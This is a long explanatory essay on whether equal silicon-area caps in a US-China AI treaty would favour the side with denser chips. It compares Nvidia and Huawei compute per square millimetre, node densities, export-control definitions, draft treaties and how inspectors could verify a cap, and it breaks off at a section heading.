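# Whether equal silicon-area caps favor the state with denser chip processes

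## What a silicon-area cap would count

A silicon-area cap is a proposed limit on the total area, in square millimetres, of the AI processors that a state may hold, or that it may make in a year. It is one of several proposals for slowing or steering AI development by treaty. Most of them work through hardware, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The United States and China matter most to any such treaty. Their chips come from factories at different levels of technology, so a square millimetre of processor in an American data centre does more computing than one made in China. People who have thought about the cap disagree on whether allowing both states the same area would treat them equally.

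### Wafers, dies and nodes

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The fab prints the same circuit onto the wafer many times in a grid, layer upon layer, then saws it into rectangles called dies. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor on sale since 2022 that analysts use as a standard unit, has a processor die of 814 square millimetres. Dividing a wafer's area of about 70,700 square millimetres by that figure gives 87 dies, but only a little over sixty fit because rectangles leave gaps at the round edge. Some of those dies are defective, and the share that works is called the yield.

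The H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the maximum of about 858 that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers who want more silicon in one product put two or more dies in a single package. A treaty that counted chips would therefore have to say whether a package with two dies is one chip or two, a question that counting area avoids.

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, such as N4 at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or N+3 at its Chinese competitor SMIC. Engineers still speak of "5-nanometre" or "7-nanometre" nodes, but these numbers no longer match any length on the chip. Transistor density is a better guide. It is the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, that a node can fit into a square millimetre, measured in millions (MTr/mm²). Published densities usually come from a formula for a standard mix of logic cells,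 and real chips fall short of them. Nvidia says the H100 has 80 billion transistors, an average of 98 MTr/mm² over the whole die.

Nvidia owns no fabs, and TSMC makes its AI processors. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips worldwide. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI processors, also used TSMC until US export rules cut it off in 2020, and it now relies increasingly on SMIC. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the Chinese AI developers Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips, while others in China mix Nvidia and domestic hardware.

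### The ceiling and the arithmetic behind it

The cap could take two forms. A stock cap limits the area that a state holds at any moment. A ceiling of 814 million square millimetres, for example, would allow a million H100 dies. A state at that ceiling could still replace old dies with new ones. A flow cap limits the area that a state makes in a year. At 163 million square millimetres a year, a state would build the same million dies in five years and then keep adding to them, unless the treaty also limited the stock.

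The drafters of a flow cap would have to choose between counting the working dies that leave the fab and counting the wafers that enter it, which would include the area of defective dies. The drafters of a stock cap would have to define which chips a state "holds". Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company rents could count against Malaysia by location, against the home country of the data centre's owner by ownership, or against China by use. US export policy has lately moved towards restricting chips by who uses them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China.

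However the treaty settles those points, the dispute over fairness turns on one identity:

computing power = area × compute per area

A silicon-area cap limits the first factor but not the second. To put numbers on them, we can use Total Processing Performance (TPP), a convenient measure of computing power from US export law. TPP is defined in the Federal Register (2025) as twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved, summed over all the processing units on the chip. A multiply-accumulate is the step D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. The rate is doubled because the industry conventionally counts this step as two operations. On that count, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.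 If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The rule excludes the faster speeds that makers quote for sparse data, where the chip can skip the zeros.

The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on dense data, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing by its area of 814 square millimetres gives 19.4 TPP per square millimetre. Suppose, for illustration, that a competitor's processor managed a third of that, about 6.5. Under equal area caps, the competitor's fleet would have a third of the computing power of a fleet of H100s, and matching one H100 would take 2,442 square millimetres of the competitor's silicon. The real ratio depends on transistor density, how fast the transistors switch, and how much of the die the designer devotes to arithmetic, so compute per area can differ between two chips from the same node.

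### Die area in US export law

The same export rule, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, already gives area a legal definition. It divides TPP by "applicable die area" and calls the result performance density. Applicable die area includes every logic die made on a node with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Manufacturers adopted them at around the 16/14-nanometre generation. The rule excludes memory dies and logic dies from older nodes. The H100's applicable die area is therefore the 814 square millimetres of its processor, which gives the performance density of 19.4 already worked out.

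A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its performance density reaches 5.92. The H100 has more than three times the TPP of the first threshold and more than three times the density of the second. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would have an area of 811 square millimetres, about the size of an H100. The density test therefore catches a small die that would have reached 4,800 if it were made at full size. According to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, added the test in October 2023 because companies could wire many small chips together to match one restricted chip. The blog's summary of the rules as of May 2026 gives the same formulas and limits for the strictest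 category.

Performance density divides computing power by die area, so a chip designer who spreads the same computing power over a larger die lowers the density and may move the chip into a lighter category. Under a silicon-area cap, the larger die would use up more of the state's allowance. A treaty therefore could not simply copy the definition of area. Leaving out dies from older nodes makes sense when area is a divisor, because otherwise a designer could lower a package's density by adding cheap old silicon. Under a cap, the same omission would let a state make unlimited numbers of AI processors on older nodes, though they would be poor ones.

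Elsewhere, the rule uses die area to estimate transistor counts. When a fab exports an advanced logic chip, the US government presumes that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. One way for the fab to rebut that is to package the die itself, outside China and the other countries under US arms embargo, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It may estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the node, although according to the rule this can come out well above the true number. On a node with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches the limit at 300 square millimetres; on a node half as dense, it does so at 600. A fab therefore already has to know the area and node of each die it wants to clear this way, and the limit allows less area on a denser node.

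US rules that limit the total computing power sold to China measure it in TPP. According to Compute Law Blog, since January 2026 a company seeking a licence to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 has had to keep the total TPP it ships there to at most half of what it ships to American users. Washington imposed this condition on sales alone, and it doesn't limit what either country owns.

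### What draft agreements count instead

The most detailed draft treaty so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations over the whole run) and monitor those above 10²². Its unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, which is computing power expressed as a number of H100s. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their processor dies have a total area of 13,024 square millimetres, less than that of a postcard. Sixteen H100-equivalents of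 a chip with a third of the compute per area would need three times as much silicon, but the draft would treat the two clusters alike.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the MIRI draft with seven other proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight proposals specify thresholds: the MIRI draft and those by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Some of these proposals also limit processing speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s).

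| Proposal | Training run banned above | Hardware threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none stated |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, four set thresholds in FLOP or H100s, and none of those uses square millimetres or wafers. At 16-bit precision, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is the speed of about 10,000 H100s. The other four proposals cover ways of checking compliance and leave the threshold open. The closest provision to a flow cap is a limit on chip production, which they find in two of the eight, the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, without giving a unit for it. A silicon-area cap therefore has no worked treaty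 text behind it, and its supporters would have to write the definitions that the drafts in FLOP and H100s already have.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have announced no negotiations on a cap on computing power, in any unit. Their talks on AI concern accidents and risk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump added that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said its lead was a year or more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported in October.

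The November agenda stayed within those bounds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to talk with Vice Premier He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies, according to the L.A. Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. US officials said beforehand that export controls were not up for negotiation.

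Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day. He said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved. That understanding rests on his account. It appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese version, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

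The two sides moved further apart on chips. The new US rule on remote access took effect on the day of the meeting, and Beijing's summary of the talks left out chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). On 1 December, the Commerce Department told some data-centre operators already serving Chinese customers that they must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A treaty on silicon area would require both governments to negotiate over hardware, which Washington has so far kept out of talks.

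### The two positions

Critics of an equal-area cap say it would be unequal in practice, because chips made at TSMC perform several times more computation per square millimetre than chips made at SMIC. They argue that a treaty meant to limit what AI systems can do has to count computing power, or at least adjust the area count for this difference.

Defenders of the cap reply that area measures how much silicon each state uses in its AI hardware, regardless of the performance its engineers achieve. They add that a state behind in chipmaking may not accept any other unit as fair.

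## The case that equal area gives the denser side more compute

Critics of an equal-area cap judge a stock of chips by how much computing it can do. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 defense of US export controls, McGuire calls the total computing power a country produces the best single measure of its AI hardware. He calculates it by multiplying each chip's performance, in TPP, by the number of chips.

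McGuire does not discuss area caps, but his measure applies to them directly. If both countries have the same chip area, the ratio of their total compute equals the ratio of their compute per area. A treaty with equal area caps would therefore give the United States a compute advantage of that size.

McGuire put the best American chips at about five times the TPP of the best Chinese ones in late 2025 and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Those figures compare whole packages, and Nvidia puts more silicon into a package than Huawei does, so the gap per square millimetre is smaller. Transistor density accounts for part of the remaining gap.

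### Transistor density by node

Designers build logic out of standard cells, ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows of equal height. To measure a node, analysts need the height of a row and the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Mark Bohr of Intel promoted the formula that turns these two lengths into a density. It averages the density of a NAND2, a simple logic gate with four transistors, and that of a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit, with weights of 60 and 40 per cent. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* takes the NAND2 to be three gate pitches wide and the flip-flop to have 32 transistors in a width of nineteen. This gives:

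density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Some older nodes need two dummy gates between neighbouring cells instead of one. Each cell is then one pitch wider, and the density falls.

The best figures for SMIC come from the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis cut the chip open and measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres. Dividing 1.474 by the product of the two, 12,996 square nanometres, gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. A MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 has the same gate pitch and a cell height of 240 nanometres, which gives 107.7 million. N+3 is therefore slightly denser than N6, even though SMIC makes it without the extreme-ultraviolet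 lithography machines that TSMC uses. SMIC relies instead on much heavier multi-patterning, in which a fab prints one fine layer in several passes.

For SMIC's previous node, N+2, Ahmad and Wagner give a cell height of 252 nanometres and a gate pitch that works out to 63. A post in the Sino Defence Forum thread *Chinese semiconductor industry* reports the same dimensions from a teardown by the chip-analysis company TechInsights, and adds that N+2 needs only one dummy gate between cells. With those dimensions, the formula gives about 93, but this is an inference from a second-hand report, not a published result.

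TSMC discloses little about its cells, so outsiders have to measure them too. Angstronomics measured a cell height of 210 nanometres and a gate pitch of 51 nanometres in electron-microscope images of an Apple phone processor made on N5, which gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, lists 138.2 for N5 and about 143 for N4, which TSMC describes as an enhanced N5. For N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre node, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* calculates 215.6. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives 224 for N3P, the refinement on which TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin processors.

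| Node | Density of the densest logic cells (MTr/mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | calculated from dimensions in Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N7 | 90.6 | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N5 | 137.6 | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N4 | about 143 | WikiChip |
| TSMC N3E | 215.6 | WikiChip Fuse |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | Epoch AI |

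TSMC's N5 and N4 are 1.2 to 1.3 times as dense as SMIC's N+3, and its N3P is twice as dense as N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also finds N+3 significantly less scaled than the 5-nanometre nodes of TSMC and Samsung.

These ratios hold for the densest cells, but AI processors also use taller cells that carry more current where speed matters. WikiChip Fuse's calculated density for N3E falls from 215.6 to 182.5 with faster cells, and to 124 with the tallest cells at a wider gate pitch. Angstronomics puts the fast cells of N5 at 92.3, close to the average over the whole H100. On-chip memory further reduces the advantage, because the memory cell in N3E is the same size as in N5. A factor of two between N3P and N+3 is therefore near the most that density alone would give a real processor.

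A treaty that relied on manufacturers' own density claims would be even less accurate. TSMC advertised N5 as 1.84 times as dense as N7, but measurements of the cells give 1.52. Angstronomics explains that TSMC had compared two layouts of a whole processor core, and that the foundry can choose which layouts to compare. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* reports that TSMC itself projected that a typical phone chip would shrink by 35 to 40 per cent, making it 1.5 to 1.7 times as dense.

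### Compute per area by chip

Compute per area for older Nvidia chips can be calculated directly from Nvidia's specifications. For newer chips it has to be estimated, because Nvidia does not publish their die areas. Epoch AI describes Blackwell, the generation after the H100, as two compute dies at the maximum printable size, which it puts at about 850 square millimetres each. The figures below therefore use about 1,700 square millimetres per package for Blackwell and assume the same for Rubin. If the real dies are smaller, Nvidia's compute per area is higher than shown.

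The A100 and H100 reach their highest TPP with 16-bit numbers. The newest Blackwell, the B300, reaches its highest with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts it at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 by 2027. The Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so Nvidia's chip, Rubin, would do 35,000 trillion, for a TPP of 140,000.

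On the Chinese side, TrendForce (2025), relaying Tom's Hardware, puts the die of Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 665 square millimetres, and the 910C has two of these dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the 910C, which gives it a TPP of 12,800. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000 at both 8 and 4 bits.

| Chip | Node | Die area (mm²) | TPP | TPP per mm² |
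|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC N7 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 4N (N5 family) | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | TSMC 4NP (N5 family) | about 1,700 | 36,000 | about 21 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | TSMC 4NP (N5 family) | about 1,700 | 54,000 | about 32 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P | about 1,700, compute dies only | about 140,000 | about 82 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm, many dies from TSMC | about 1,330 | 12,800 | 9.6 |
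| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | about 800 | 8,000 | 10.0 |

The H100 delivers about twice as much compute per square millimetre as either Ascend. The B300 delivers 3.2 times as much as the Ascend 950, and Rubin about eight times. The Rubin figure somewhat overstates Nvidia's compute per square millimetre because it leaves out the separate dies that now hold the circuits for moving data in and out, which a silicon-area cap might well count. Photographs that purport to show the Ascend 950 suggest that Huawei has also moved these circuits to separate dies, so the omission affects both rows.

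Epoch AI puts the per-chip gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 at 6.75 times, more than double the gap per square millimetre. The two figures differ because Nvidia uses about 2.1 times as much silicon per package, and under an area cap that silicon would count against the American allowance.

Under the same ceiling of 814 million square millimetres, the area of a million H100 dies, China would have the computing power of about 510,000 H100s if it filled its allowance with Ascend 950s. The United States would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents with B300s, or 4.2 million with Rubin. For equal computing power, the treaty would have to give China three times the American area if the United States used B300s, or eight times if it used Rubin.

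McGuire reports that the computing power needed for a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that pace, 3.2 times the computing power equals roughly ten months of growth, and eight times equals roughly eighteen. If both states devoted the same share of their chips to training, the leader could do training runs too large for the laggard to match. The laggard could not close the gap by building more chips, since it would already be at its cap.

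#### How far the Ascend figures can be trusted

The Ascend 910C is weak evidence about SMIC. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million dies for the 910B and 910C in 2023 and 2024, after Huawei got around the US ban. Epoch AI traces about $500 million of these wafers to purchases through the company Sophgo. Notebookcheck reported that a teardown of a 910C had found TSMC dies, and TSMC replied that the analysts had already examined the same die in October 2024. Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC knows how many 910C dies SMIC has made. The 9.6 in the table is therefore for a Huawei design made largely by TSMC.

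The Ascend 950 is better evidence because, according to Epoch AI, SMIC makes its compute dies on N+3. Its area is less certain. Epoch AI reports two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and attributes the choice to yield, since smaller dies have fewer defects on an immature process. The investment newsletter Convequity wrote in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* that the compute die "seems to be monolithic", a single piece, but gave no measurement. Epoch AI's account is more detailed and fits a purported image of the package with two compute dies in the centre. No published teardown has settled the question of one die or two, and an error of 100 square millimetres in the total area would change the figure of 10.0 to between 8.9 and 11.4.

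Huawei's first product with the chip is also slower than the roadmap promised. The Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR version of the chip, does 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second instead of 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. That gives it a TPP of 6,240, or 7.8 per square millimetre, and raises the B300's advantage per square millimetre from 3.2 times to 4.1 times. The card also has less memory than the full 950PR, so Huawei may have disabled parts of the chip, perhaps to use dies with defects. A cap on area would still count any disabled parts.

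Huawei cut the silicon in each package by 40 per cent between the 910C and the 950, and TPP fell in proportion, so TPP per square millimetre did not change. That is a poor result for a node about 25 per cent denser than TSMC's N7, though some of the area went into circuits that make the chip easier to program. McGuire takes the fall in TPP as a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips. The fall came from using less silicon, but his broader point about SMIC still holds, since Huawei would be expected to move to smaller dies if large ones had too many defects.

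### How much of the advantage comes from the node

Negotiators could correct for only part of the leader's advantage by weighting each square millimetre by the density of its node, because Nvidia's products show that the advantage does not come entirely from denser transistors.

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 on TSMC's N7 process and the H100 two years later on 4N, a version of N5 made for Nvidia. According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 has 54.2 billion transistors in 826 square millimetres, or 66 million per square millimetre, and the H100 has 98 million per square millimetre. The chips' actual transistor density rose 1.5 times, almost exactly the 1.52 that Angstronomics measured between the two nodes. Compute per area rose 3.2 times, from 6.0 to 19.4.

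The remaining factor of about 2.1 has two parts. Nvidia changed the architecture so that more of the chip's transistors do arithmetic in each clock cycle. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, the blocks that multiply matrices, where the A100 has 432, and each does twice as many 16-bit operations per cycle. Per transistor, that is 1.65 times as much arithmetic. The clock also runs faster, at about 1.83 billion cycles a second against 1.41 billion, a gain of 1.3. The whole increase breaks down as:

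3.2 = 1.5 (transistors per mm²) × 1.65 (operations per transistor per cycle) × 1.3 (clock speed)

The node also accounts for part of the faster clock. TSMC says that N5 transistors switch 15 per cent faster than N7 transistors at the same power, or use 30 per cent less power at the same speed. Including that 15 per cent raises the node's contribution from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.7. A 3.2-fold gain equals 1.7 doublings, of which the node supplied between 0.6 and 0.8. The rest came from Nvidia's design work and the extra power its designers allowed for.

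A chip can only use as many transistors as its owner can power and cool. Compute per area equals compute per watt times watts per square millimetre. The A100 draws 400 watts and the H100 draws 700, so the H100 uses nearly 1.8 times as much power per square millimetre. It also does 1.8 times as much work per watt, so the two factors contributed equally to the 3.2-fold gain in compute per area. A state could raise watts per square millimetre by improving cooling and paying for more electricity, on any node that tolerated the heat.

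New number formats did not contribute to the ratio of 3.2. The H100 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 does not, and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is double its 16-bit rate at half the bit length, so its TPP is unchanged. A developer whose model tolerates 8-bit arithmetic still gets twice the useful work from the same silicon, a gain that TPP does not count.

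The H100 and Blackwell make a cleaner test, because TSMC makes both on close relatives of N5. The B200 does about 21 TPP per square millimetre, only a tenth more than the H100. The B300, on the same process as the B200, does about 32, or 1.6 times the H100's figure. Nvidia did this by raising the rate for 4-bit arithmetic by half between the two Blackwell versions and by packing transistors more tightly than in the H100. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors over 1,700 square millimetres, or about 122 MTr/mm², against 98 for the H100. So design choices within one family of nodes changed compute per area by more than the whole difference in cell density between N4 and SMIC's N+3.

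Huawei's designers have made similar gains. The 910C does 1.6 times as much computation per square millimetre as Nvidia's A100, although both are made on 7-nanometre processes, largely TSMC's in the case of the 910C. McGuire himself counts the 910B and 910C among the most powerful chips made at that node. The A100 also devotes some of its area to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers do not.

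Put next to the density table, these comparisons show what a density-weighted cap would leave uncorrected:

| Comparison | Ratio of compute per area | Ratio of cell density | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 against 910C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| B300 against Ascend 950 | 3.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | about 2.5 |
| Rubin against Ascend 950 | 8.2 | 2.0 | about 4 |

The last column does not reflect American design alone, because a better node also has transistors that do the same work at a lower voltage, which density figures don't measure. Ahmad and Wagner found N+3 as dense as N6, but the Kirin 9030 did not show performance or efficiency to match. In their comparison, Apple's low-power phone core is 20 per cent faster at integer work than Huawei's fastest core, and draws 1 watt rather than 4.5. They attribute the gap to both the node and Huawei's core design, without estimating how much each contributes.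 Phone cores are very different from AI processors, but the Atlas 350 is also inefficient. It draws 600 watts for a TPP of 6,240, or about 10 TPP per watt, compared with 23 for the H100 and 12 for the A100, which uses a node from 2018.

Heat therefore explains more of the Ascend 950's lag behind the H100 than transistor count does. The Atlas 350 already runs at about 0.75 watts per square millimetre, not far below the H100's 0.86, so Huawei has little room to speed the chip up by giving it more power. The H100 does 2.5 times as much work per square millimetre, nearly all because it does about 2.2 times as much work per watt. If N+3 behaved like N7, TSMC's step from N7 to N5, which cuts power by 30 per cent, would account for a factor of about 1.4 of that 2.2. The remaining factor of 1.5 would come from some mixture of SMIC's less mature process and Huawei's design.

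The leader gets more TPP from the same area allowance whether its advantage comes from TSMC's lithography or Nvidia's engineers. The source of the advantage does matter for the remedy, because any correction based on the node alone would leave the United States with at least a third more computing power than China, and two to four times as much with current chips. A negotiator who wanted equal computing power would have to count TPP.

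### Advertised and delivered performance

TPP is a peak rate, the speed of a chip whose arithmetic units are never idle. Real units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and how busy they can be kept depends on software. McGuire and Epoch AI both expect that accounting for this would widen the American lead.

The most often quoted evidence concerns the Ascend 910C, which has 81 per cent of the H100's TPP. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that it performs 60 per cent as well as the H100. If so, the H100's advantage per square millimetre rises from a factor of 2.0 to 2.7. McGuire gives the result in three forms. In one place the 910C does 60 per cent of the H100's work. In another the H100 is "60 percent better", which would put the 910C at 62.5 per cent. An appendix instead compares the 910C with the H200,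 which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. These differences barely change the arithmetic, but McGuire doesn't say what task the researchers ran, and one result on an unnamed task can't show how the chips compare on everything a state would use them for.

DeepSeek's experience with training supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, which is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Software alone can change a chip's output nearly fivefold. SemiAnalysis measured a rack of B300s producing 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models, and 9,228 with another. Chinese developers could make up much of their disadvantage by improving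 their software, and they have good reason to try while they are short of chips.

Number formats widen the gap for the older Ascend 910C. It has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a model that an H100 runs at 8 bits has to run at 16 on the 910C unless its developers convert it to 8-bit integers. With the H100 at 8 bits and the 910C at 16, the H100 does 2.4 trillion operations a second per square millimetre and the 910C does 0.6 trillion, a fourfold gap, compared with twofold by TPP. Huawei closed that part of the gap with the Ascend 950, which supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit rate of 1.25 trillion per square millimetre is double the 910C's 16-bit rate, although TPP per square millimetre is flat.

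The side with less dense chips would also have to spread its work over more of them. Equal area allows about 2.1 Ascend 950 packages for every B300, and the more chips share a job, the more time goes to passing data between them. Huawei tries to make up for this by wiring very large groups together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips at high speed, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with large systems, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how well its largest ones work.

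Memory is the main exception to the rule that real use favors Nvidia. A trained model rereads its parameters for each new word it writes, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic does. The 950DT, the Ascend 950 version that Huawei designed for this work, moves 4 terabytes a second, or 5.0 gigabytes per square millimetre of its compute dies. The B300 moves 8 terabytes, or 4.7 gigabytes per square millimetre. On tasks limited by memory speed, equal area would give the two chips roughly equal capacity, and the threefold American advantage in TPP would matter little.

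Huawei can make only small numbers of the 950DT for now because high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. The 950PR, which it makes in greater volume, has slower memory, with a bandwidth of 2.0 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of compute die. Nvidia's newer Rubin has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, or about 13 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is 2.6 times the 950DT's figure. Critics of the cap can therefore fairly claim that it leaves the United States with a large advantage in training and a smaller one in serving models to users. The size of the serving advantage depends on which Ascend and Nvidia chips fill the two allowances.

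## The case that area is the even-handed unit

Supporters of an equal-area cap can accept all of these measurements. They hold that a treaty treats two states equally if it sets the same limit on the silicon each may use and lets each get what it can from that silicon.

Nobody appears to have published a treaty proposal for equal silicon-area caps, in English or in Chinese. The nearest proposals limit chip production for other purposes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting the supply of silicon wafers to keep certain actors from making advanced chips, and having inspectors check that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips. Authors who discuss a ceiling on a state's hardware express it as computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses the combined speed of an owner's AI hardware,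 and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the total compute in data centres. Plan A, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China inspect each other's chip factories, also has a ceiling on compute, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The five essays in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language report from Tsinghua University on AI in the two countries, cover safety, cooperation, paths to general AI, military uses and disinformation, but none is about compute ceilings.

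The five arguments below are therefore a construction. The named sources supply premises, and none of them concludes that a treaty should count area.

### Counting silicon without testing it

Anyone with a sample of a chip can measure the area of its dies. Inspectors would pick one unit of each model at random, open the package and measure the processor dies, then count the packages in each data centre. If they found 612,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with about 1,330 square millimetres of processor die, the total would be 814 million square millimetres, the area of a million H100 dies. They would not need to run programs on the chips or see circuit diagrams. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them into the data centres. Chips that report their own location,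 an alternative to inspection, would probably need better protection against tampering first.

Area is also harder to fake than speed. A state could set a chip's firmware to run slowly during a test and restore full speed after the inspectors left, but it could not temporarily shrink a die.

Secrecy gives the laggard, the state behind in chipmaking, a further reason to like this method. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two rival states pausing AI development, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security. The model leaves out this security risk, but its results depend heavily on the cost of monitoring. In its main example, both states have reason to keep to the pause for 18.9 months. This rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and if it costs twice as much,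 they never have reason to keep to the pause.

Capping area would probably save much less than half the work of verification, because a TPP cap also needs only one measurement per chip model and the same count of packages. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished chip apart. Astral Codex Ten reports that since January 2026 the US government has made chipmakers send certain chips bound for China to an outside lab, which confirms that they are no faster than the maker reported. Counting the chips is harder. Epoch AI has to rely on third-party analysts for its figures on Huawei's output, and a treaty that capped area would start with the same lack of direct data.

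Inspectors would also have to decide which dies are AI processors, and the usual definitions depend on performance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts a chip as relevant to AI if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its TPP per square millimetre is at least 4. Under that definition, inspectors would have to work out each chip's performance before they could add up the area. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring* offers a way round this, because current AI chips can be recognised by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplication circuits. Inspectors can see the memory without studying the processor, but a state could then build AI chips with ordinary memory and claim they fall outside the cap.

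### Limiting what a state puts in

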